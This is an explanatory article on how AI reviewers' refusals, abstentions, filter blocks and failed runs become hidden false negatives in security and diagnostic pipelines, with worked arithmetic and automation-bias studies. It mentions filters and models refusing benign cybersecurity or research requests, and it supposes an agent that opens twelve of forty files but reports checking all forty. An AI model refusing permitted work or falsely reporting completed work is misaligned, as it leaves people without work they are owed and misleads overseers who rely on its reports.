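# When an AI assistant's refusal or failure to finish becomes a hidden false negative

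## What counts as a non-answer and how it becomes a missed case

AI systems now review many security alerts, code changes, medical cases and documents before a person does. Usually the system returns a verdict, either that it found a problem or that it found none. A non-answer is any outcome in which it returns no verdict. This can happen because the system is unsure, a safety rule stops it, or software breaks. A non-answer does little harm as long as everyone downstream knows that the case still needs review. But if a program or a person mistakes it for "nothing found", a case with a real problem leaves the queue under the same label as a harmless one.

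### One alert, from arrival to closure

In an invented but ordinary case, monitoring software on a company laptop raises an alert because a script has just downloaded a second program from an unfamiliar address. A triage program sends the alert and the script to a language model and asks for a list of findings. The script is real attack code, and a safety filter at the model's provider stops the request. The triage program receives a normal, successful reply with nothing in it, so it stores an empty list. The analyst's screen shows a red banner for each stored finding, so it shows none for this alert. The analyst, who has a long queue, sees an AI-reviewed alert with no warning and closes it as harmless.

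Anthropic documents the empty reply in *Refusals and fallback*, a guide for programmers who build on its Claude models. The guide's example has HTTP status 200 (the web's code for success), an empty content list, and "refusal" as the reason for stopping. Its policy category is "cyber", and the guide warns that benign cybersecurity work can trigger this category too.

The closed alert is a false negative, a real problem that the review process records as no problem. It is also a hidden false negative, because it arose when a person or system treated a non-answer as a clean result. Nobody judged the script harmless. Sensitivity is the share of real problems that a reviewer or process catches. If 100 attacks arrive in a month and 90 are detected, sensitivity is 90%. A model and the process around it can have quite different sensitivities. In the example, the model made no error about the script,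 but the process still missed it.

Triage sorts incoming cases into those to close, those to queue and those that need attention now. Every case must go into one of these groups, so a case without a verdict goes wherever the program's author decided to send cases without findings, quite possibly without considering refusals. If the script had been harmless, the same steps would have closed the case correctly. Where most alerts are harmless, the fault therefore usually produces the right outcome and can go unnoticed for a long time.

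### Four kinds of non-answer

An abstention is a non-answer that a system gives because it has low confidence in its answer or predicts that the answer would be wrong. Some designers build systems to abstain, as in selective prediction, where a model answers only some cases and leaves the rest to a person. An abstention indicates that the case is hard for that system, but not whether the case contains a problem.

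A refusal is a non-answer that occurs because the model or its provider treats the request or its content as disallowed. The reader learns that something in the request resembled forbidden material, which is weak evidence for a security team that routinely submits suspicious material. The trigger may also lie outside the case itself. Anthropic has a refusal category for prompts that ask a model to reproduce its internal reasoning, and a common trigger is a "reasoning" field in the requested output. A pipeline that asks for a verdict and a "reasoning" field could therefore collect refusals on routine cases. The choice of system also matters a great deal. In its May 2026 snapshot, *RefusalBench*, a test built from biological research prompts, found strict refusal rates from 0.1% to 94.6% across 19 frontier models given identical prompts.

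A guardrail block is a refusal by a safety filter around the model, not by the model itself. The filter can block a reply even when the model doesn't refuse. Which of these refusals can occur in a test depends on its set-up. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces an index of how models handle harmful and harmless requests. The firm ran open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on local machines without safety classifiers, so any refusal was the model's own. It tested proprietary models through their makers' endpoints, where filters can also block replies.

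A block reveals at most a reason code about the case, and often less. Anthropic describes an empty category as a normal, permanent value for refusals that fit no named policy area. Google's *Safety and content filters* likewise includes a code for prompts blocked for an unspecified reason. A block can also result from other cases. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the company can temporarily suspend access to its cybersecurity models when suspicious traffic exceeds a threshold. The suspension can cover a whole organisation if that organisation does not label its end users individually. OpenAI expects this to affect only a small portion of traffic and concedes that it may occasionally flag legitimate defensive work. When a team is suspended this way, its review of new alerts fails because of what earlier alerts contained.

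A failure to finish is a non-answer caused by a crash, timeout, length limit, unreadable input or broken tool. Some of these failures are unrelated to the case, such as the errors OpenAI documents for overloaded servers and an exhausted credit balance. Others depend on the case. OpenAI notes that a complex request can time out, and its reference page *Cancel a response* lists separate error codes for images that are too large, empty or in an unsupported format. Long, damaged and odd files will fail more often than short, tidy ones, and an attacker may be able to make a file long or damaged.

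Some non-answers fit more than one category. Google has a catch-all code, "OTHER", for blocked prompts, and notes with it that its Gemini interface does not support every language. A document in an unsupported language might therefore come back as a blocked prompt. This could count as a guardrail block or a failure to finish, but either way nobody has reviewed the document.

### What the calling program receives

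When a program calls a hosted model through an API (an interface for requests from other software), the HTTP status shows whether the request went through. Another field in a successful reply gives the reason the model stopped writing. Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* defines seven values for this field, including "end_turn" for a natural end. OpenAI uses "stop" for a natural end, "length" for a reply that reached its limit on tokens (the units in which models read and write text), and "content_filter" for content that its filters removed. Google's *GenerateContentResponse* has a longer list, with codes for forbidden terms, sensitive personal information and invalid tool calls.

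Google also handles a safety block in two ways. *Safety and content filters* describes an interface that returns a blocked reply with no text and the reason "SAFETY". *Safety settings* describes the Interactions interface, where a block makes the whole request fail with HTTP error 400. A program that checks for neither would probably crash on the error, which somebody would notice, but continue past the empty reply. Google leaves its adjustable filters off by default on Gemini 2.5 and later models, so these blocks mostly affect teams that have turned the filters on.

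| Kind of non-answer | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | Ordinary text, `end_turn` | Ordinary text, `stop` | Ordinary text, `STOP` |
| Refusal by the model | Ordinary text, or `refusal` (Anthropic's guides differ) | A separate `refusal` field in structured replies | No code of its own, so presumably text with `STOP` |
| Guardrail block | HTTP 200 with `refusal`, sometimes no content | `content_filter`, or an error such as `cyber_policy` | `SAFETY` with no text, or HTTP 400 with the code `safety` |
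| Failure to finish | `max_tokens`, `model_context_window_exceeded`, or an HTTP error | `length`, or an error such as 429, 500 or 503 | `MAX_TOKENS`, `MALFORMED_FUNCTION_CALL` |

None of the three companies has a code for abstention. A model can express uncertainty only in its text or in whatever format the calling program requested, and the API treats the reply as a normal completion.

The model's own refusals are the hardest to detect. In Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier's refusal carries the "refusal" stop reason, a failed input check returns a 400 error, and the model's own refusal arrives as standard text. Suppose one reply reads "I can't help with analysing this script" and another reads "I see no problems in this script". Both come with a success code, a block of text and a natural end. A program that scans for the word "malicious" will find it in neither. According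 to an Anthropic billing guide for the Claude Fable 5 model, however, the model's own refusals also carry the "refusal" stop reason. Anthropic is moving its refusal handling towards that single signal, which may explain the mismatch. Until the two accounts agree, a pipeline has to handle refusals that arrive as ordinary text.

OpenAI's Structured Outputs feature addresses part of this problem. It forces a reply into a format that the programmer defines, and puts any safety refusal in a separate field where software can detect it. The feature helps less with abstention. The format must mark every field as required and may not allow extra ones, so if it contains only a list of findings, there is nowhere to record uncertainty. For input that does not fit the task, OpenAI suggests telling the model to return "empty parameters, or a specific sentence". Empty parameters make sense when the task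 is to extract calendar events from an email, but in a review task an empty list of findings means that no problems were found, so the instruction would turn abstentions into clearances in the model's output itself. A specific sentence is safer there. Without any instruction, the model may invent content to fill the format.

Checking the stop reason does not catch every non-answer. Anthropic reports that Claude sometimes returns an empty reply, two or three tokens long, with the normal stop reason "end_turn", typically after receiving tool results. A program therefore has to check both that the reply ended normally and that it contains a verdict.

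### Four points where the non-answer can disappear

The invented alert first went wrong in the program that reads the output. One of the code samples in Anthropic's guide sends refusals and truncated replies to their own handlers, then treats everything else as an answer and returns its first piece of text, or an empty string if there is none. That is reasonable in a chat application, but in a review pipeline the empty string would go on to a parser, which could well count zero findings. A refusal can also interrupt a reply partway through, and Anthropic tells programmers to discard the partial output. A program that keeps it may store only the first two findings of ten, and the result looks like a finished review with two findings.

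Libraries between the provider and the pipeline can also lose information, and the pipeline can only tell kinds of non-answer apart if every layer beneath it preserves the difference. Docs.rs' *Enum StopReason* documents a client library in the Rust programming language whose stop reasons closely follow Anthropic's. The library turns any value it does not recognise into "Other" and discards the original. Its list lacks the value for a full context window (the limit on how much text a model can take in), so a case too long for the model would presumably reach the pipeline as "Other". Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK government's AI Security Institute, relabels a refusal by Anthropic's classifiers as "content_filter" but keeps the details in a second field. Strands Agents, a framework for building AI agents, has separate values for a content filter, a guardrail, a refusal, a token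 limit and a cancellation.

If a screen shows only findings, the analyst sees the same blank space whether the review found nothing or never took place. Showing the raw reply does not solve the problem. In *Anthropic Stop Reasons in Production*, Anhaia describes a polite refusal that a program logged as a normal answer and passed on to the user. He presents it as a typical story from new products but names no incident, so it illustrates the fault but does not establish how common it is.

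The person may then misinterpret the non-answer. The analyst in the example read a blank as a clearance. Psychologists call it an omission error when someone misses a problem because an automated aid did not point it out. People can also misjudge a non-answer they can see. In the Google forum thread *Gemini 2.5 Flash Preview 05-20 is treating my prompt as unsafe*, a developer posting as One_people received no text and the message that the "finish_reason is 2", and complained of a safety block. The reply pointed to the safety settings. But counting from zero in Google's list of reasons, 2 is the token limit. If that reading is right, both people mistook a failure to finish for a guardrail block, and changing the safety settings would not have helped.

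The loss becomes hard to reverse at the last stage, when it enters the performance statistics. Anthropic warns that monitoring based only on error rates will miss refusals, because they are returned as successful responses. In a batch job, even a refused request has the result "succeeded". A dashboard could therefore show no errors on a day when a tenth of the alerts received no review. Evaluations can also mislead. An evaluator who drops the unanswered cases measures the model's sensitivity only on the cases it answers, which may be far from the sensitivity of the whole process. One who scores them as "no problem" counts the misses but attributes them to the model's poor judgement, and may look for a better model when the fault is in a short piece of code. The closed alert also stays in the archive as harmless, so the team may use it as an example of harmless activity when training or testing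 its next tool.

### Wrong verdicts and false reports of finished work

Two other failures also end with a real problem closed as harmless. In the first, the model reads the attack script and confidently returns "benign". This is a false negative, but it isn't hidden, because an auditor can look up the verdict and dispute it. A better model or a second reader might catch the error, but handling refusals more carefully would not help. In the second, the model should have abstained but invents content to fill a required format, so it also returns a verdict.

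In the second case, an AI agent with forty files to check opens twelve and writes that it has checked all forty and found nothing. The reply has text, a normal ending and a clear verdict, so it passes every test of form. Only a comparison with the log of files the agent opened would expose the false report. The cases can overlap. If a broken tool returned nothing for the other twenty-eight files, the false report also hides a failure to finish, which may appear only in the log of tool calls.

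## The arithmetic of abstention and missing verdicts

In this invented example, a security team receives 10,000 alerts in a month, and 100 of them are real attacks. A language model reviews the alerts and returns no verdict on 500, of which 30 are real. It answers the other 9,500, which include 70 real attacks, and catches 66 of those. It also flags 430 harmless alerts. The team could calculate a sensitivity of 94%, 93% or 66%, depending on where the 500 unanswered alerts go and whether anyone counts them.

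### When a model should decline to answer

The theory of abstention is much older than language models. In *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010) count Chow's papers of 1957 and 1970 among the earliest studies. Chow's reject rule assigns a fixed penalty c to declining to answer, a penalty of 1 to a wrong answer, and none to a right one. If the model's best answer has probability p of being right, the expected penalty for giving it is 1 − p. The model should therefore answer only when 1 − p is below c, which means p must be above 1 − c. If c is 0.1, the model must be more than 90% sure. If there are only two possible answers and c is above 0.5, the model should never abstain, because the more likely answer is right at least half the time.

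Chow assumed that the probabilities are fully known. A deployed model has only an estimate of p, and if that estimate is overconfident, the model will answer cases it should have declined. The rule also weights a missed attack and a false alarm equally, which few security teams would accept.

El-Yaniv and Wiener describe a system that can decline as a pair of functions. The predictor f gives a label to each case, and the selection function g gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that the system answers that case at all. Two averages then describe the system:

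coverage = E[g(X)]

risk = E[loss(f(X), Y) × g(X)] / E[g(X)]

E stands for the average over all cases, X for a case and Y for its true label. Coverage is the share of cases that get an answer, and risk is the error rate on those answers. In the invented month, coverage is 95%. The model makes 434 errors on 9,500 answers (4 misses and 430 false alarms), so its risk is about 4.6%.

A designer can usually lower the risk by giving up coverage. One approach is to set a penalty for rejecting a case, as Chow did. Another, which *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) contrasts with Chow's, is to fix a tolerable risk, say 2%, and look for the rule that answers as many cases as possible within it. A system that rejects everything has zero risk, but El-Yaniv and Wiener asked whether a system could guarantee zero risk and still answer something. It can if the problem is noise-free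 and the list of candidate rules is finite. The system keeps every rule that fits the training examples and answers only when all of them agree. The share of rejected cases then shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of training examples. With an infinite list, a system that must never err may have to reject every case, and this happens on some data distributions even for simple linear classifiers.

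Risk is a poor guide to missed attacks, though, because attacks are rare. If the team closes all 500 unanswered alerts as harmless, it adds 30 errors to the 434. The error rate over all 10,000 alerts is still about 4.6%, but sensitivity falls from 94% to 66%.

The formalism also covers unplanned non-answers, but its benefits don't apply to them. If a server fails on 5% of requests at random, g is 0.95 for every case and cancels out of the risk formula, so the team loses coverage without gaining accuracy. Whether a safety filter blocks a case does depend on the case, but there is no particular reason to expect the model to judge the blocked cases badly, and some of them may be the month's easiest attacks to judge.

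### Learning to defer

In selective prediction a rejected case drops out of the calculation. Learning to defer keeps it in, by modelling the person who receives it. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, train two functions together: a classifier h, and a rejector r that equals 1 when the case should go to an expert. If m is the expert's answer, the expected error of the whole system is

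E[ 1{h(x) ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 0} + 1{m ≠ y} × 1{r(x) = 1} ]

where 1{...} equals 1 if the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise. If a constant c replaces the expert's error, the formula reduces to the older framework with a fixed price for rejection.

The best rule is to defer a case when the expert's probability of getting it right is at least as high as the model's highest probability for any label. If the model's highest probability is 80%, it should hand over an alert that the analyst would judge correctly 90% of the time and keep one that the analyst would judge correctly only 70% of the time, even if 80% is below the confidence threshold in Chow's rule.

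Training the classifier and the rejector jointly can matter a great deal. Mozannar and Sontag give a toy case with two groups of data, a classifier that can only draw a straight line, and an expert who classifies the larger group perfectly, partly by using information the model lacks. A classifier trained alone tries to fit both groups and is likely to fit neither. Trained with the rejector, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit only the smaller one. Their method treats "defer" as one more label the model can choose, and needs only samples of the expert's past decisions.

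In the later paper *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024), the penalty for deferring can reflect the consultation itself as well as the expert's mistakes. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) builds on literature that includes methods for handling several experts, workload limits and missing expert labels.

The formula also describes the hidden false negative. A pipeline that closes every alert the model doesn't answer is, in effect, deferring to an expert who calls every alert harmless. That expert is right only when the alert is harmless, so deferring can never beat the model's own best guess. If the designers trained the rejector for an analyst who is right 90% of the time, and a programmer later set the pipeline to close deferred alerts automatically, the system would close its hardest alerts and miss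 every real attack among them.

Even when a person does receive the case, the calculation assumes that the expert's answer m depends on the case and its true label but not on the deferral. The 2024 paper calls the expert "a fixed predictor". In most simulated evaluations, researchers collect human and AI decisions separately and then calculate the combined results. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, began this way with wildlife photographs. They searched for the range of model scores in which handing the image to a person would most improve accuracy, with a cap on how many images people had to see. On past labels, individual people were right 96.1% of the time and the model 97.2%, and choosing perfectly between the two for each image would have reached 99.4%.

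Those labels came from people who did not know that an AI had passed the image to them. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) explicitly states the assumption that when an AI abstains and says so, people decide as if no AI were involved. Both groups then tested this assumption with human participants, and it did not hold in either experiment.

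### Four ways to count a missing verdict

Medical researchers have argued about this kind of counting for decades, because scans blur and needle biopsies sometimes contain no cells. The usual table for a diagnostic test has two rows, positive and negative, and two columns, for patients with and without the disease. A three-by-two table adds a row for results that nobody could evaluate. For the invented month it looks like this:

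| Model's output | Real attack | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 66 | 430 | 496 |
| No verdict | 30 | 470 | 500 |
| Cleared | 4 | 9,000 | 9,004 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

An evaluator can drop the middle row, add it to the cleared alerts or add it to the flagged ones. The "intention to diagnose" approach is harsher than any of these because it counts every missing verdict as an error, either a false negative if the problem is real or a false positive if the case is harmless.

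Schütz (2013) measured how much the choice of table matters for CT scans of the coronary arteries. The doctoral thesis, *Die Sechsfeldertafel in Kombination mit einer Intention-to-Diagnose Herangehensweise*, is based on a 2012 BMJ paper with Schlattmann and Dewey. Only 26 of the 120 eligible studies gave enough detail to build both tables. Across those 26, with 2,298 patients, pooled sensitivity was 98.2% with the two-by-two table and 92.7% with the three-by-two table. Switching to the three-by-two table thus raised the share of diseased patients counted as missed from under 2% to over 7% for the same scans.

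Ma, Suri and Chu (2014) refitted the same 26 studies in *A trivariate meta-analysis of diagnostic studies accounting for prevalence and non-evaluable subjects* and compared all four methods. Their estimates differ slightly from Schütz's. In the table below, specificity is the share of harmless cases, or healthy patients, that the test correctly classifies as negative.

| Treatment of non-answers | Alerts: sensitivity | Alerts: specificity | CT scans: sensitivity | CT scans: specificity |
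|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropped | 94.3% | 95.4% | 98.0% | 87.4% |
| Counted as negative | 66.0% | 95.7% | 91.7% | 89.0% |
| Counted as positive | 96.0% | 90.9% | 98.1% | 75.9% |
| Intention to diagnose | 66.0% | 90.9% | 91.7% | 76.2% |

Counting non-answers as positive makes sensitivity look excellent but increases false alarms. In *Diagnostic Accuracy of Coronary CT Angiography*, a study of candidates for heart-valve replacement, 78 of 285 vessels were unreadable. Including them lowered overall accuracy from 87% to 66% and the share of positive results that were correct from 56% to 27%. The share of negative results that were correct stayed at 95%, as expected if the researchers counted unreadable vessels as diseased.

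Shinkins, Thompson and colleagues say in *Diagnostic accuracy studies* that how a team counts inconclusive results should depend on what happens to the patient next. In their example, a CT scan for bladder cancer was inconclusive in 15% of patients. With those patients excluded, its sensitivity was 94% and its specificity 100%. But a doctor who sees an inconclusive scan would send the patient for an internal examination with a camera, just as after a positive scan. When inconclusive scans were treated as positive, sensitivity was 95% and specificity 83%, and the share of patients counted as positive who had cancer fell from 99% to 58%.

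The same principle settles the alert example. If the software closes the 500 alerts, they are negatives, and the sensitivity of the process is 66%. If they go to reviewers who catch 90% of real attacks, the reviewers find 27 of the 30 and the process catches 93 of 100. In general,

process sensitivity = (1 − w) × s + w × e

where w is the share of real problems that receive no verdict, s is the model's sensitivity on the cases it answers, and e is the share of unanswered real problems that the follow-up catches. With w at 0.30, every ten points lost from e cost the whole process three. Reviewers who caught 70% instead of 90%, perhaps because they took the model's silence as mildly reassuring, would bring it down to 87%. The assumption that people behave as if no AI existed is an assumption about e.

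Readers often can't do this sum from published accuracy figures. STARD, the main reporting standard for studies of diagnostic accuracy, has an item on how researchers handled indeterminate results. EQUATOR Network's *Indeterminate results* encourages authors to report how many results were indeterminate and why, including failures to complete the test, and notes rates as high as 40% for some tests. Shinkins and colleagues found that only 35% of 1,156 studies met the equivalent item in an earlier version of the standard. EQUATOR Network's *The STARD-AI reporting guideline for diagnostic accuracy studies using artificial intelligence* records a version for AI from September 2025, and *The STARD-AI (Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic accuracy-Artificial Intelligence) checklist* keeps the item on indeterminate results and a separate one on missing data. Authors can satisfy both items by stating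 that they excluded these cases, even if the exclusion makes the model look more accurate.

### Missing at random, and the limits of bounds

Ma and colleagues dispute that intention to diagnose gives the more accurate figure. Their argument assumes that results are what statisticians call missing at random. Sick patients may get unreadable scans more often than healthy ones, but among the sick, an unreadable scan must be equally likely whether the test would have caught or missed the disease. The sick patients with readable scans are then a fair sample of all sick patients, so dropping the rest leaves sensitivity unbiased. Ma and colleagues simulated 5,000 meta-analyses with a true sensitivity of 70%, a true specificity of 90% and a tenth of results missing in both groups. Dropping the missing results gave estimates within 1% of both true values, while intention to diagnose put each about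 12% too low.

Even in their simulations, dropping missing results distorted the estimated prevalence of the disease by 8% to 10% when the share missing differed between sick and healthy patients. It also distorted the estimated chance that a positive or negative result was correct.

The two sides estimate different quantities. Dropping the non-answers estimates how good the test is when it works, which a team needs to know if it wants to predict how the model would perform once the refusals stopped. Intention to diagnose gives the share of real problems that the test finds when used once on everyone. In a pipeline that closes non-answers, 66% is a count of the attacks caught, and the other 34 got through regardless of why the verdicts were missing. *Diagnosis of obstructive coronary artery disease using computed tomography angiography*, a later meta-analysis, explicitly uses intention to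 diagnose as a worst-case scenario, which seems the fairest description of it as an estimate of the test itself.

Missing at random is also a strong assumption for an AI reviewer. Attack scripts that trip a safety filter may be blatant ones that the model would have caught easily, in which case 94% understates its ability. Files that crash the parser may be cleverly disguised attacks, which would make 94% too high. Data are missing not at random when the chance of a gap still depends on something the evaluator can't see after accounting for everything recorded. In that case, the data alone can't correct the estimate, but they can bound it. The model might have caught none of the 30 unanswered attacks or all of them, so its sensitivity with full coverage lies between 66% and 96%.

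The researchers in the CT studies knew who was ill because every patient had a second, more reliable test, but the security team running a live pipeline doesn't know that 30 of the 500 unanswered alerts are real. If the team closes those alerts and knows only that the model caught 66 of the 70 attacks among the alerts it answered, anywhere from 0 to 500 of the closed alerts could be real attacks. The sensitivity of the process could then be anywhere from 12% (66 of 570) to 94% (66 of 70).

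Bounds that wide are useless for most decisions, but a small audit narrows them. Suppose the team investigates 100 of the 500 at random and finds 6 real attacks. The 95% confidence interval for the share of real attacks runs from about 2% to 13%, or from 11 to 63 attacks among the 500. That puts the sensitivity of the process between roughly 50% and 81%. The range is still wide, but it excludes the 94% that the team would otherwise have reported.

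The figure of 66 out of 70 also needs an audit. *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* (Pavlou, Kurtz and Song, 2021) describes verification bias, which arises when only some patients receive the more reliable test. If only patients who first tested positive receive it, the measured sensitivity is too high. Similarly, a security team that investigates only flagged alerts would find 66 attacks and no misses, and could report a sensitivity of 100%.

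### How much a non-answer reveals about the case

A likelihood ratio measures how far a result should change the estimated chance of a problem. For a non-answer, it is the share of real attacks that receive no verdict divided by the share of harmless alerts that receive none. In the example, 30 of 100 real attacks and 470 of 9,900 harmless alerts got no verdict, so the ratio is 0.30/0.0475, or about 6.3. The odds of a real attack before the review were 1 to 99. Multiplying them by 6.3 gives 6.3 to 99, so an alert without a verdict has a 6% chance of being a real attack, six times the chance for an alert picked at random.

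The table gives the 6% directly, as 30 out of 500. The ratio is useful because it can also apply to a month with a different rate of attacks, provided that the model still fails on the same kinds of case. The same ratio would imply a chance of about 0.6% if only one alert in 1,000 were real, and about 41% if one in ten were.

In the other two rows of the table, a flagged alert has a ratio of 15 and a 13% chance of being real, while a cleared alert has a ratio of 0.044 and a chance of about 0.04%. At 6%, the unanswered alerts are much closer to the flagged ones. They are about 135 times as likely to be real as the cleared ones, with which a carelessly written program would group them. Reviewers who worked through all 500 unanswered alerts would find 27 attacks, compared with four or five in a random 500.

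Shinkins and colleagues describe an older classification that fits these numbers. An intermediate result has a ratio between those of a negative and a positive result. An indeterminate result has a ratio of about 1, so it adds nothing to what the doctor already knew. An uninterpretable result comes from a test that did not work properly, but Shinkins and colleagues warn that it can be informative too. In one heart ultrasound study, whether doctors could read the image was related to the weight of the valve, which calcium deposits had increased. Ma and colleagues mention an X-ray examination of the bile ducts that gives uninterpretable results more often in patients without the disease, so a failed test makes the disease less likely.

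A single ratio can also hide differences between kinds of non-answer. Suppose that 100 of the 500 were guardrail blocks, 26 of them real attacks, and that the other 400 were timeouts, 4 of them real. The blocks then have a ratio of about 35 and the timeouts a ratio of 1, but the combined ratio is still 6.3. A team can only discover this if it records the kinds separately. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026), a benchmark of language models that grade other models' output, logs refusals flagged by the provider separately from output that its software could not parse.

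A non-answer can be far from a clean result. *Non-diagnostic stereotactic intracranial biopsies*, a 15-year review at one institution, reports 23 patients whose brain biopsies yielded no diagnosis. The biopsy had missed real disease in 14 of them and had not in 7, and the other 2 were lost to follow-up. The share of misses is therefore between 61% and 70%, depending on those two. These patients already had a suspicious lesion, so the result shows how often a non-answer can hide a real case when the starting probability is high. It is a poor guide to a queue in which 99% of cases are harmless.

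Non-answers can also be unrelated to whether an alert is real. If a server outage removes 5% of the 10,000 alerts at random, 5 real attacks and 495 harmless alerts go without a verdict. The ratio of the non-answer rates for real and harmless alerts is 0.05/0.05, or 1, so the chance that an unanswered alert is real stays at 1%. Leaving these alerts out of the calculation does not bias the estimate of the model's sensitivity, which remains 94%. But if the software closes them, the process catches only about 90 of the 100 attacks. Sending them to reviewers who catch 90% of real attacks would bring the total back to about 94.

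A ratio of 1 therefore doesn't justify closing the alert. The chance that it is a real attack is still 1%, the same as on arrival, whereas the chance for an alert that the model has examined and cleared is about 0.06% in this version of the month. For a non-answer to be as reassuring as a clearance in the original example, its ratio would have to be about 0.044. If 4.75% of harmless alerts go unanswered, that ratio would require no more than about one in 500 real attacks to go unanswered.

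## Experiments on what people do when an aid stays silent

When a team sends its unanswered alerts to a person, the lack of an answer from the AI may affect how carefully that person looks. Psychologists have studied this question since the 1990s, mostly with aids that detect most problems and give no signal for the rest. They use the term automation bias for the tendency to let an automated aid replace one's own checking. It leads to omission errors, in which a person misses a problem the aid did not point out, and commission errors, in which a person follows a wrong warning or instruction without checking it or despite evidence against it.

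### Six events that the aid did not announce

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick ran the best-known experiment on omission errors. Skitka describes it in *Automation*, a report to NASA. Eighty students each sat alone at a simple flight simulator and used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target. They also had to press a button whenever the aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. If a student didn't respond to a gauge, it returned to normal after ten seconds. The eight trials, each a little more than eight minutes long, included 100 of these marker and gauge events.

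Half the students had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. The researchers warned them that it might miss some events or give faulty information, but that the gauges and the map were always accurate. The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed 2.44 of these six on average, and students without it missed 0.18. Any button press counted as a response, even the wrong one, so a miss meant that the student had done nothing at all. The share of these events that students noticed was therefore about 97% without the aid and 59% with it. (Skitka's discussion puts the second figure at 65%, which doesn't match the reported average.)

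On six other events the aid gave a wrong instruction, and students followed it 3.92 times on average. Students with the aid still did better overall than students without it, with 88.67 correct responses out of 100 against 83.68, because they did much better on the 88 events that the aid handled properly. These totals hide a more than tenfold increase in misses on the events that the aid failed to announce.

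On average, the students estimated that the aid announced 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%, so they did not think it was infallible. But those who missed more events tended to believe that the aid made them more accurate and took over responsibility for the gauges and the map. The aid doesn't seem to have freed much attention for other work. Students who had it tracked the target no better than students without it, and rated the task as equally difficult.

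In a second experiment, Skitka's group tested several remedies on 144 students, all of whom had the aid. Of these, 48 worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew while the other helped monitor the instruments and did multiplication problems. The researchers told some students that they could check the aid's instructions and others that they must. They taught a third group about both kinds of error and how to prevent them, including by watching the instruments when the aid had announced nothing. Half of all students also saw the word "Verify" next to each instruction.

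Participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events, and none of the remedies made a statistically significant difference to that number. Teaching people about the errors did reduce commission errors, from 3.84 out of six with ordinary training to 2.59. Adding a second person reduced neither kind of error. The experiment had 48 crews of each size, which could have been too few to detect a modest benefit. The co-pilots also had arithmetic to do, but second reviewers in real workplaces usually have other work too.

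The word "Verify" unsurprisingly failed to prevent omissions, because it appeared next to instructions and an unannounced event came with none. A notice such as "AI findings may be wrong" has the same weakness if the software prints it beside each finding, because an analyst whose screen shows no findings won't see it.

### Acting on a warning and relying on its absence

Meyer, who studied warning systems, gave these two ways of following an aid separate names. Compliance means acting because the system has given a warning, and reliance means taking no action because it has not. If a cockpit light warns of ice in the carburettor, a pilot who responds when it comes on is complying, and one who doesn't check for ice while it stays off is relying on it. Alberdi, Strigini and colleagues (2009) write in *Why are people's decisions sometimes worse with computer support?* that undue compliance produces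 commission errors and undue reliance produces omission errors.

*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) suggested that compliance and reliance may be separate dimensions of trust. If so, a person can doubt an aid's warnings and still trust its silence. The training result fits this, since teaching students about both errors changed how they responded to instructions but had no detectable effect on what they did when they received none.

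An aid that gives many false alarms can even encourage this combination. Suppose it marks 90% of real problems and 70% of harmless cases. A mark then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3, so it barely changes the odds of a problem. The absence of a mark has a ratio of 0.1/0.3, which cuts the odds to a third. After a few months, a user could correctly learn that the marks mean little and that unmarked cases are usually fine.

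### Cancers that the tool left unmarked

Computer-aided detection (CAD) tools for breast screening mark areas of a mammogram that might contain cancer, and a trained reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests. In a British trial with 50 readers and 180 cases, one such tool had no significant effect on average, but the trial included few cancers that the tool had missed.

Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues therefore put together a new set of 60 cases, 30 of them cancers, for *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004). The tool had missed 20 of the cancers, marking only the wrong areas on 11 and nothing on 9. Twenty readers from the earlier trial examined the set with the tool's output. They recalled so few of the cancers that the researchers recruited 19 other readers to examine the same films without the output. The table shows the share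 of correct decisions, which were to recall a patient with cancer or not to recall one without.

| Type of case | Readers with the tool | Readers without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Cancer, correctly marked | 81% | 90% |
| Cancer, marked only in the wrong place | 53% | 66% |
| Cancer, unmarked | 21% | 46% |
| Normal, marked | 92% | 87% |
| Normal, unmarked | 94% | 88% |

After six experienced readers had reviewed the cancers, the researchers set aside six as likely undetectable. On the remaining unmarked cancers, readers with the tool were right 33% of the time, compared with 54% for readers without it.

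The main weakness of this comparison is that the researchers could not randomly assign readers to the two groups, because they planned the second study only after seeing the results of the first. Readers with the tool also did worse on the correctly marked cancers, where it should have helped them. That gap was not statistically significant, but it might mean these readers were more reluctant to recall patients. In that case, the missing marks would explain only part of the 25-point difference on unmarked cancers.

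Using the tool cut readers' recall rate from 12% to 6% among healthy patients whose films the tool left unmarked. Recalls of patients with unmarked cancers also fell by about half, from 46% to 21%. Readers seem to have treated the absence of marks as evidence against cancer, which spared some healthy patients further tests but also meant that some patients with cancer missed the tests they needed.

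Better evidence comes from the original trial, in which the same people read the same cases with and without the tool. *Computer Aided Detection*, a handbook chapter by Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, describes a reanalysis of 5,839 reports that recorded which features each reader had noticed. With the tool, readers were more likely to notice marked cancers and consider them malignant, and less likely to do either with unmarked ones. These effects roughly cancelled out, which is why the trial had found no change on average. The chapter cites similar results from two other groups. In one of those studies, by Taplin and colleagues, 19 radiologists read 341 mammograms twice and were less likely to identify visible cancers that the tool had not marked.

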